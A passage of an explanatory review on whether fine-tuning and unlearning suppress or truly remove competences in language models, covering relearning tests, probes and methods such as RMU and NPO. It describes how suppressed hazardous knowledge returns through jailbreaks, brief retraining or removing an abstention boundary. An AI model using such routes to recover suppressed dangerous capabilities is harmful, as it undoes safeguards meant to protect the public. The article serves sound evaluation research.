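# Which kinds of model competence resist suppression by fine-tuning

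## What does it mean for a competence to resist suppression?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights and feed the network an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next pieces more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights in the same way, but with a much smaller and more selective collection of text, such as example dialogues or answers that people have rated. It therefore modifies a network that already has most of its abilities.

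Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put the pretraining of Olmo 3, an openly published model, at 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). They put its post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn it into an assistant, at 45 billion. The researchers also measured how much extra information a pretrained model needs to do well at a given task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph.

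Fine-tuning that adds little information can still change most of a network's weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, often leaves only 5–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, typically leaves 70% or more unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar range for reinforcement learning, 68.5% to 96.0%. These counts do not show whether the changes reached the mechanism behind any particular ability.

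Fine-tuning that suppresses a competence in a model's answers often seems to leave the underlying information in the network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six openly available models, before and after fine-tuning, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated the two classes well. The models' own answers did not, and fine-tuning made them worse on average. On negated statements, fine-tuning improved the answers. Probes could tell almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true, but several pretrained models failed to use this information in their answers until they were fine-tuned. In both cases, fine-tuning mainly changed how the models used information already in the network to answer, although Laubrock also found some changes to the information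 itself.

A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a competence, so the definitions here separate having a competence from showing it. A competence is something a model knows or can do, whether or not its answers currently show it. Suppression is training that stops a competence from showing. Removal is a change that leaves the competence as thoroughly absent as in a model that never learned it. A competence resists suppression if training meant to suppress it fails, or works only on the examples used. How easily the competence can be restored is a separate matter, since one that is easy to suppress may be just as easy to restore.

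Developers want to suppress some competences for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give the safety example of knowledge that would help someone attack computer systems or build biological weapons. Developers usually train the model to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users can get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts crafted to defeat them), and anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training by further fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the dangerous texts out of the data and pretrain again. These problems have led to interest in unlearning, which in the broad sense means any method of suppressing or removing chosen knowledge or skills in a trained model. Developers usually supply a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose,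 and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

### Four kinds of competence

Factual recall means retrieving a particular stored association. The question "What is the capital of Peru?" gives no clue to the answer, so "Lima" must come from the model's weights. A classification heuristic is a quick rule for sorting material supplied in the prompt. For example, a model might be asked whether "A man is asleep on the sofa" entails "The man is awake". Apart from a grasp of the language, everything needed to answer is in the prompt.

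Procedural reasoning means carrying out a series of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, as in multiplying 47 by 86. World knowledge is the broad, mostly unwritten understanding of how things behave. For example, a model can correctly answer whether a boot full of sand or a paper napkin would better hold a door open, even if it was never trained on a sentence about boots and doors.

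Real tasks mix these kinds of competence. Multiplying 47 by 86 involves recalling that seven times six is 42, and a word problem also requires reading comprehension. General knowledge can also help a model answer questions meant to test recall. In an example from Deeb and Roger, a model that doesn't remember when the World Health Organization was founded can still rule out a million years ago, so only a choice between close dates, such as 1948 and 1949, isolates the stored fact. They also found that WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, includes questions that test skill as well as questions of fact. It is therefore hard to tell which kind of competence a fall in a WMDP score reflects.

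Toxicity is a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way, rather than a competence, because it needs no special knowledge. This difference affects how well a training objective works. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reports that an objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24% across the models tested.

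### Four tests, from lenient to strict

The most lenient test is whether the model's answers change on the examples used in the suppression training. On questions with two options, a model that has lost the competence should score about 50%. A model that scores 0% can still tell right answers from wrong ones and is giving the wrong ones.

A stricter test is whether the suppression extends to new examples of the same task. If training on a thousand entailment questions suppresses the competence only on those questions, the developer has achieved very little. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) found in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* that when a model is trained on random answers, how far the forgetting extends to new examples varies enormously between tasks.

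The probe test examines a model's activations rather than its answers. A researcher records the activations as the model reads each question, trains a linear probe to predict the correct answer from them, and tests the probe on new questions. If the probe does no better than guessing, the information can still be in the weights without appearing in the activations in a form that a linear probe can detect. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a method that pushes the activations for forget-set texts toward a random direction, yet jailbreaks still extract the hidden material from those models.

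In the relearning test, the researcher retrains the model briefly and measures how fast the competence returns. Deeb and Roger point out that speed alone does not show that the competence survived suppression, because a model that never learned to multiply will also learn if someone teaches it. The researcher therefore has to compare the treated model with an oracle model, one trained from scratch without the data that teach the unwanted competence. The treated model passes only if it relearns no faster than the oracle. For facts, a cleaner test is to retrain the model on some of the suppressed facts and ask about others that cannot be inferred from them.

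The retraining test approximates an exact criterion. Let *Y* be the answer to an unguessable question, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the information as fully removed if and only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) is zero. If the date of the World Health Organization's founding were fully removed, for example, the final weights would not be predictably different had it been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, and retraining can overstate how much information the developer removed. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow, so a model treated with one of them may appear to lack the information if an examiner tries only a few retraining settings.

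A hypothetical case shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose a model has learned which river each of 200 fictitious towns stands on. The towns are split evenly among ten rivers, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. A developer uses 100 of the towns for suppression training and holds out the other 100. An examiner later retrains the model on the correct rivers for the first 100 towns and tests it on the held-out towns. An oracle model that was never trained on any of the towns goes through the same procedure.

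| Measurement (invented figures) | Before suppression | After suppression | Oracle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 100 towns used in suppression | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct answers, 100 other towns | 97% | 12% | 10% |
| Probe accuracy, 100 other towns | 95% | 11% | 10% |
| Correct answers, 100 other towns, after retraining on the first 100 | 97% | 70% | 10% |

The treated model looks like the oracle in every row but the last. Retraining on the first 100 towns gives it no information about the rest, so the 70% can only come from associations that survived in the weights. The suppression training had blocked these associations, and retraining on half of the towns removed the block for the other half too. Researchers sometimes call such a small masking change a wrapper.

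Real models behave in much this way. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with oracle models. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the two, probes recovered the right city 11–17% of the time after the NPO method and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the oracle. After retraining on half of the people, the unlearned models produced the right cities for the other half more readily than the oracle did after the same retraining. RMU scored 0.82 and NPO 0.58 to 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 means the unlearned model and the oracle cannot be told apart and 1 means they separate completely. The NPO margin is modest, and the study covers only small models and one type of fact. However, Kaleem had first checked the measures on models whose lower layers were frozen during unlearning, which ensured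 that the facts were still there. Probing and retraining both detected the facts in those models, although the models' answers did not reveal them.

Kaleem also found a sign of unlearning in the output probabilities. A model that was not trained on data about a person should not rank that person's true city below the others, yet every unlearned model gave the correct city a far lower probability than the oracle did. Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had been trained on, but the rest was specific to the forget set.

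A model can also stop showing a skill without fully losing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that could multiply and divide and trained it until its outputs almost exactly matched those of an oracle model that had learned only addition and subtraction. The trained model no longer showed the unwanted skill in its behaviour, but when retrained, it recovered the skill much faster than the oracle acquired it.

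How strict a test a developer needs depends on the attacker. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with three levels: behavioural suppression, attenuation of internal representations, and true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. It considers suppression sufficient against someone who only sends queries to try to extract copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge it calls for true forgetting, because a determined attacker may have the weights. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting.

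### What researchers mean by "unlearning"

This literature is hard to read partly because "unlearning" refers to different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two of these. Untraining undoes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, *S*. If *A*(*D*) is the model that results from training on data *D*, untraining aims at *A*(*D* ∖ *S*). Unlearning, in the paper's proposed sense, treats *S* as a sample of a wider behaviour or concept and aims at *A*(*D* ∖ *S*<sup>full</sup>), where *S*<sup>full</sup> contains every training example of that behaviour or concept.

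They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to delete two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the deleted star, because stars were rare. After perfect unlearning, it recognises neither shape. If the deleted examples made no difference individually, perfect untraining leaves the original model unchanged.

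Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make nearly the same distinction but use the word for the opposite category. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and use terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for the rest. They object that the wider goals depend on somebody's policy. For example, if a model is to lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Deletion also has awkward consequences. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical solutions that it had no right to use. A model that refuses those exact problems still has the general skill it gained from the solutions. Under this definition, that skill must be removed too, unless a model retrained without the solutions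 would also have it.

Each goal has its own standard of success, and that matters more than the dispute over the label. The new-example test is irrelevant to a person who asks a company to delete their records, because they don't care whether the model also forgets other people's. But a developer who wants a model to lose the ability to plan a cyber-attack needs that test.

Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition works only when a competence comes from an identifiable part of the training data. Very general capabilities may arise from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out. This problem affects some of the four kinds more than others. It is easy to build an oracle trained without an invented person's birth city, and Lee and colleagues could build one without multiplication because they controlled the arithmetic data. But it is unclear what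 data one would delete to produce a model that is ignorant of how household objects behave and otherwise normal, so the strictest test may lack a usable baseline for world knowledge.

### Piecing the comparison together

No study appears to have compared all four kinds of competence using the same tests, models and methods. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with 21 tasks that include entailment, physical commonsense and mathematics, but they deliberately excluded factual recall. Atil and colleagues compared dangerous knowledge with toxicity. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) compares types of fact, and the results differ widely even among these. After NPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the score on questions about names fell from 51.0% to 1.7%, while the score on questions about parents and family was still 31.0%.

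The comparison therefore has to draw on experiments that differ in several ways. With every method, more forgetting means more damage to the rest of the model, so a competence may seem resistant only because the researchers stopped earlier. Contrasts within a single experiment are more reliable than contrasts between papers, since the choice of model alone can reverse a result. In Kaleem's experiments, RMU reduced accuracy on the cities targeted for forgetting to 15% in Qwen3, but with the same facts in GPT-2 it could not bring accuracy below 99% without exceeding the permitted damage to general text prediction.

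## Which skills disappear when a model is trained on random answers?

Zhang and colleagues tried to suppress different skills, one at a time, in Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. For each skill, they trained the model on real questions, each paired at random with either the right answer or a wrong one, with equal probability.

### One procedure for every task

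The researchers first turned every task into a choice between the right answer and a wrong one picked at random from the other options. They calculated how probable the model made each answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and counted the more probable one as its choice, so the model didn't have to write anything. Each task had up to 1,000 training questions. Some public datasets repeat training questions in their test sets, so the researchers left those questions out of the test.

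The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on right answers and kept the version that scored best on a separate validation set, which put every skill near its best before the suppression began. They then continued training on the same questions, but in each epoch (one pass through the training set) they randomly picked either the right or the wrong answer to each question and trained the model to give it.

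The answers are drawn afresh in every epoch, so the training doesn't teach any particular mistake. Over 100 epochs, the model is trained on the right answer to a question about 50 times and on the wrong one about 50 times. If *p* is the probability of the right answer when only the two options count, the average penalty for the question is −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = ½. The training therefore pushes the model towards giving both answers equal probability, and its predictions on the training questions do become nearly random. The experiment tests whether the same happens on new questions.

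Zhang and colleagues used two measures, both calculated on new questions. The forget gap is the accuracy after forgetting minus ½, so a gap of zero means that the model is guessing. The forget ratio compares the loss with the most that the model could have lost:

forget ratio = (fine-tuned accuracy − accuracy after forgetting) / (fine-tuned accuracy − ½)

A ratio of 1 means complete forgetting and a ratio of 0 means none. A model that scores 55% after forgetting is 5 points above the 50% chance level, whatever it scored before. If it scored 95% after fine-tuning, the ratio is 40/45, or 0.89, and the training has suppressed nearly all of the skill. If it scored only 56%, the ratio is 1/6, or 0.17, because the model had little skill to begin with and kept most of it.

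The ratio is the fairer measure, but it is unreliable for tasks the model never did well. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is about 1.6 points. If the accuracy measured after forgetting is off by that much, the ratio shifts by about 0.03 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

### What the model lost

Zhang and colleagues report 21 tasks but name only 19. The table shows accuracy on new questions after forgetting, with 100 training questions and with 1,000.

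| Task | What the model has to judge | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 59% | 50% |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 57% | 50% |
| CB | Whether a short text supports a claim | 61% | 50% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 71% | 50% |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 62% | 50% |
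| COPA | Which event is the likelier cause or effect | 51% | 50% |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 77% | 50% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 66% | 50% |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 52% | 56% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about biomedical research | 73% | 63% |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 63% | 66% |
| PIQA | Which method achieves a practical goal | 71% | 69% |
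| SciQ | Science exam questions | 84% | 76% |
| CREAK | Whether a claim about a person or thing is true | 71% | 77% |
| ToxiGen | Whether a statement is toxic | 80% | 77% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment across many kinds of text | 61% | 79% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 77% | 80% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 84% | 86% |
| WNLI | Entailment that depends on a pronoun | 97% | 97% |

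Zhang and colleagues conclude that commonsense tasks tend to resist forgetting, while judgements of grammar and entailment are forgotten more easily. The clearest cases fit this pattern. CoLA, RTE, QNLI and WiC, which a model can do by applying a quick rule to the prompt, all fell to 50%. PIQA, SciQ and ARC Easy, which draw on knowledge of how the world works, ended at 69%, 76% and 86%.

There are large exceptions, however. MultiNLI is an entailment task like RTE, yet the model scored 79% on it. It also scored 80% on MRPC, which only requires comparing two sentences, and 97% on WNLI. Conversely, its score on ARC Challenge fell to 50%, although the test covers the same school subjects as ARC Easy. Its scores on BoolQ and COPA also fell to 50%. Zhang and colleagues list COPA with the language tasks, but it tests everyday cause and effect.

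The four tasks classed as commonsense reasoning (PIQA, CREAK and the two ARC sets) average 70.5% after forgetting, and the ten classed as language understanding average 62.2%. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the range within either group, which runs from 50% to 86% in the first and from 50% to 97% in the second. The averages also ignore how well the model did each task beforehand. The kind of skill gives some indication of whether random answers will suppress it, but a developer couldn't rely on it to predict the result for any particular task.

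Two of the resistant scores are easy to misread. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that had lost the skill and always answered "yes" would score about 67%. The 80% score is only about 13 points above that. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements, so its 77% score doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce them.

Zhang and colleagues used the runs with 100 questions to check whether forgetting had failed to generalize for lack of data. They judged the levels similar to those with 1,000 questions and ruled out the number of examples as the main explanation. That conclusion holds for the resistant tasks. Of the eleven that stayed above 50% with 1,000 questions, six had scored lower with 100, four higher and one the same. It doesn't hold for the eight tasks that were suppressed with 1,000 questions. With 100, only COPA was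 near chance, and the other seven scored between 57% and 77%. MultiNLI, by contrast, rose from 61% with the small set to 79% with the large one, so the smaller experiment would have put it among the tasks that are fairly easy to suppress.

### How the training schedule shapes the figures

Eight tasks have exactly the same score partly because of a stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs, stopping early if accuracy on the test questions dropped below 50%. A score of 50% is therefore the accuracy when training stopped, and it might have fallen further or recovered with more training. The score also doesn't show how long suppression took, since it would be the same whether accuracy dropped in the third epoch or the ninety-ninth.

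The rule also uses the test questions to decide when to stop, which biases the result towards forgetting. If a model's accuracy wavers around 53%, one unlucky epoch can take it below the threshold, and the accuracy from that epoch becomes the final score. This is more likely for tasks with few test questions, where accuracy fluctuates more. The resistant tasks avoid this problem because they went through all 100 epochs, so short training can't explain their scores either.

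Some skills may have survived because the training was gentle. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.003 when the model learned the right answers and 0.0001, thirty times lower, when it learned the random ones. The researchers chose the low rate because a high enough rate will destroy any skill, and they wanted forgetting to happen gradually. A "resistant" skill here is one that survived 100 epochs at this rate.

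On some tasks, accuracy after forgetting fell but stayed above that of the original pretrained model, so training on random answers did not fully undo even what the model had just learned. Zhang and colleagues compare this to hysteresis in physics, where a system's state depends on its history as well as on the forces now acting on it. Some of the asymmetry may instead come from the much lower learning rate used for forgetting.

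They made two further checks. In the first, they always trained on the wrong answer instead of tossing a coin. A model that fully adopts the flipped answers should score one minus its fine-tuned accuracy, so the forget ratio needs a different denominator:

forget ratio = (fine-tuned accuracy − accuracy after forgetting) / (fine-tuned accuracy − (1 − fine-tuned accuracy))

With flipped answers, the floor for a model with a fine-tuned accuracy of 90% is 10%, so a fall to 50% gives a ratio of 0.5 instead of 1. The tasks that resisted training on random answers also resisted training on flipped ones. The second check repeated the experiment with GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-2 (124 million). Both started from lower accuracies than Llama 2, but the pattern across tasks was broadly the same.

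### Random answers to one task damage another

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on random answers to one task and then tested it on the others. How much the model forgot depended mostly on the task they tested and much less on the task they had trained it to forget. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered new science questions correctly but began to answer entailment questions at random. Performance on many tasks fell more when the random answers were for a different task. The model's skill at commonsense questions resisted training on random answers to them, yet that training generally damaged other skills the most.

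If RTE accuracy also falls when a model is trained on random answers to many unrelated tasks, its fall to 50% after training on random answers to RTE questions doesn't show that the training acted on the entailment skill in particular. The skill may just be fragile. A developer who tried to suppress scientific knowledge in this way could leave that knowledge in place and damage something else.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found a similar pattern in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much worse each resulting model became at predicting about 140,000 documents of the kind used in pretraining. Let *z<sub>ij</sub>* be the increase in error on document *j* after training on task *i*. The simplest description is *z<sub>ij</sub>* ≈ *α<sub>i</sub>β<sub>j</sub>*,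 where *α<sub>i</sub>* is how much task *i* generally worsens predictions and *β<sub>j</sub>* is how much predictions of document *j* generally worsen. If this were exact, the same documents would be affected most whatever the model learned. This approximation accounted for more than half of the variation, and adding two more terms of the same form raised the share to at least 69%. The similarity between a task and a document had almost no correlation with the increase in error.

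Jin and Ren also found a more complicated pattern in newer models. Three terms explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in OLMo 2. In recent models, what is forgotten may therefore depend more on what the model is learning than it did in Llama 2.

Some of the damage across tasks may come from the extra training rather than from the random answers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained one model on a false fact and a twin on the true version. On a broad test of school and professional subjects, the first model scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below its twin. In a second pair, the gaps were 8 points and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training. Zhang and colleagues' comparison across tasks lacks a similar control, a model trained for just as long on the right answers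 to the other task.

The form of the answers might also matter, though it can't be the whole explanation. In tasks such as RTE and CoLA, every question has the same two options, for example "yes" and "no", so training on random answers could teach the model to be indifferent between those words wherever they appear. In PIQA or SciQ, each question has its own answers, so indifference about one question's options needn't carry over to the next. But performance held up on MRPC and WNLI, which have fixed options, and fell on COPA and ARC Challenge, which have different answers for every question. The form of the answers also wouldn't explain why training on random answers to science questions damages performance on entailment questions, since the two share no options.

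### Weak predictors

Developers can't rely on a task's difficulty to predict which skills random answers will suppress. ARC Challenge is much harder than ARC Easy and lost far more, but across all the tasks, accuracy after fine-tuning didn't determine the forget ratio.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether confidence predicts forgetting. They measured confidence before forgetting as the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, and reasoned that overturning a strong preference would take a larger change to the weights. Their paper is inconsistent about the result. In the abstract they report a weak link between low confidence and more generalizable forgetting, and in the body they call confidence partially predictive, but in the conclusion they write that neither difficulty nor confidence predicts whether a model forgets a task. With only 19 tasks, a weak trend is hard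 to tell from none, so confidence is at best a poor predictor.

Zhang and colleagues are consistent about a third candidate predictor of forgetting, the variance of the hidden states (the activations at a given layer). They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then summed the variances of the individual activations across the questions in a task, which gives the trace of the covariance matrix. The model forgot more on tasks with lower variance. One plausible reason is that when all the questions in a task produce similar activations, an update that changes some of the answers will change the rest too. When the activations are far apart, the update can affect only questions similar to the training questions. The experiment shows only an association, and Zhang and colleagues call the variance "somewhat predictive", but a developer can calculate it without knowing any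 of the right answers.

None of these measures predicted which individual questions within a task the model would forget. The only pattern found at that level was that models tend to forget last the questions they learn first. This relation was weak but consistent across tasks.

### The skill is still there

Training on random answers reduced the model to guessing on some tasks without removing the underlying skills. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the fifth-last layer to judge whether a given answer to a question was right, and tested them on new questions. The probes did about as well after the random training as before it, even on tasks where the model's own choices had become guesses. By this test, the skills needed for CoLA and ARC Easy both survived, so the difference between CoLA at 50% and ARC Easy at 86% reflects how easily each skill is suppressed.

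The experiment can't show how quickly the skills would return. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models on right answers, but they did this to compare the order in which the models got examples right again. They also had no oracle model to compare them with.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that a model that has memorized a wrong sum can still do the addition and then override the result. They trained very small models from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong sums. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong sums almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly. The researchers then decoded the activations layer by layer while a model processed an addition for which it had memorized a wrong sum. At the second layer, the decoded first digit was correct about half the time and matched the memorized error only about 10% of the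 time. One layer later, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one almost everywhere.

Something similar may happen when Llama 2 learns random answers to science questions but can still answer new questions. The parallel is loose because Du and colleagues made at most 10% of the answers wrong and kept them fixed, so the model could memorize them. They expect the skill to collapse when the share of wrong answers is high enough.

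Training on wrong answers sometimes changes the activations too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some of the labels reversed. With 40% reversed, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% in GPT-2, from 94.4% to 57.7% in the half-billion-weight Qwen2, and from 94.1% to 85.1% in Llama 2 7B. Probe accuracy also diverged from that of the model trained on clean labels, mainly in the later layers, where most of the information about the task is. The order of training may explain why Zhang and colleagues got a different result. Their models learned each task from right answers before they saw random ones, whereas these models learned the task from the faulty labels from the start.

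### What two options and an old model leave open

Choosing between two given answers is a lenient test of a skill, since a model may recognise a right answer that it would never produce. In the review experiment, where models had to write the label themselves, the pretrained Llama 2 scored 1.1% before fine-tuning on clean labels and 94.1% after. The model likely knew something about the tone of reviews beforehand, so much of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer to write.

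The format of a question can also change how much forgetting researchers find. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to the same facts and tested the results in different question formats. One method cut the probability of the right answer by nearly 50% in fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 14.6% in another format. Two methods that train on questions and answers worked best on questions of that type and worst on multiple choice. Scores on two-option questions may therefore understate how much training on random answers would change what a model writes.

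No direct replication on a newer model appears to exist. The nearest later experiments let models write out their reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues' test of mathematics did not. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, collected 48,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tuned models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on either those with right final answers or those with wrong ones. Models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on right ones. They also improved on the problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B averaged 32.2% on mathematics tests before fine-tuning, 35.4% after training on correct reasoning and 38.4% after training on reasoning with wrong conclusions.

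These results are consistent with the fall to 56% on MathQA. A wrong solution usually contains many sensible steps, and Yu and colleagues argue that the models learn this way of working rather than the wrong result. A random answer without any working contains no such steps to learn from. The comparison shows that making the training answers wrong is not, by itself, a reliable way to suppress a skill that a model exercises by writing out its steps.

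Wrong training data can still make a much stronger model perform badly. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect material about code, health, law and finance. The original model outperformed nearly every version trained on a significant amount of incorrect material. The researchers tested only the models' answers, so the results can't show whether the models lost the knowledge.

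Other methods can suppress the kinds of skills that survived training on random answers. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used a model's own solutions to programming problems as the forget set and mathematics problems as the retain set. The model's success rate in programming fell further than with any other method compared, and the paper reports that it kept its mathematical ability. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes a method that needs no training. The researchers found that questions calling on the same skill produce activations in the same region, so they drew a boundary around that region and made the model abstain when a question's activations fell inside it. For most of the skills they tested, including mathematics and Python programming, performance dropped by over 80% in relative terms, while other skills lost less than 10%. The method doesn't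 change the weights, so anyone who has them can recover the skill by running the model without the boundary.

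## Can single facts be suppressed, and do they stay suppressed?

Zhang and colleagues did not test factual recall. Developers who want a model to lose a fact rarely train it on random answers. Instead, they use training objectives designed to remove facts, and the model usually soon stops giving the answer. Whether the fact stays suppressed depends on the method and on how the model learned it. In 2024, researchers retrained models on other facts, and the suppressed facts from pretraining came back almost completely. Some newer methods prevent most of this recovery.

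### How fact unlearning works

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving a particular answer to a question, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives that answer. Ordinary training on the answer lowers the loss, −log *p*, which makes the answer more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, changes the weights in the opposite direction to raise the loss. Because −log *p* can grow without limit, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can keep damaging the model after the answer has disappeared.

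Developers therefore usually add a term that protects the retain set. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the combined objective, which the training tries to minimize, as

*L* = E<sub>forget</sub>[*L*<sub>forget</sub>] + *α* E<sub>retain</sub>[*L*<sub>retain</sub>]

Here E is the average over the forget set or the retain set, *L*<sub>retain</sub> is the ordinary loss on material the model should keep, and *α* sets how heavily damage to that material counts. The common methods differ in what they use for *L*<sub>forget</sub>:

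- Gradient ascent uses log *p*. With the retain term added, its usual name is gradient difference.
- NPO uses (2/*β*) log(1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup>), where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the answer's probability before unlearning and *β* is a constant. Once *p* is far below *p*<sub>0</sub>, this term is close to zero and the pressure on the weights fades.
- Training toward a substitute answer uses −log *p<sub>s</sub>*, where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability of a replacement such as "I don't know" or a wrong answer.

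The retain term limits the damage but can't prevent all of it. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in many ways, and some of them, such as losing the meaning of "capital", affect other facts too. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight updates for different sentences and estimated that unlearning the French capital weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakens the French fact.

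Training a model to give a substitute answer can leave its knowledge of the fact almost intact. Krishnan and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, along with questions about half of the people. They then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the others. The models still scored at least 98% when completing those people's biographies.

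### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger designed the test behind the earlier example of towns and rivers. They unlearned a whole set of facts, retrained the model on a random part of it, *T*, and tested the model on the rest, *V*. If the model recovers facts in *V*, those facts can't have been erased, because nothing in *T* teaches them.

That holds only if the facts are independent, meaning that nobody could guess one from the others and the rest of the training data. If *T* included the year a war ended, for example, a model could estimate the year of the peace treaty in *V* without having stored it. The researchers therefore chose or filtered their questions to limit such overlap. They used the years of major twentieth-century events, exam questions from separate groups of subjects, a filtered version of WMDP, and invented people's birthdays. As a check, they took a model not trained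 on the birthdays and trained it on those in *T*. Its best accuracy on *V* was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing among four options.

In each case they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. To avoid testing only one wording, they unlearned plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. The main comparison included only runs that lost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material.

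The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every unlearning method. The rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scores 68%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 60%, or roughly four fifths of the original margin over guessing. Retraining recovered the years of events even when the researchers had applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

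The results were different for the birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was close to that of the model that had never seen them. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, which left the stored facts in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The low recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers therefore suggests that these methods erased most of the birthdays, although Kaleem later found faint traces of similar facts in a comparison with oracle models.

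A high score after retraining is strong evidence that the facts survived. A low score is weaker evidence that they are gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on *T* might not recover any of the facts in *V*.

### Why one set of facts brings back another

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that ordinary unlearning creates one shared inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks all the forgotten facts together. Retraining on any of them removes it for all. Their method, layered unlearning, is meant to create several inhibitors instead. The developer splits the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearns in stages:

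1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

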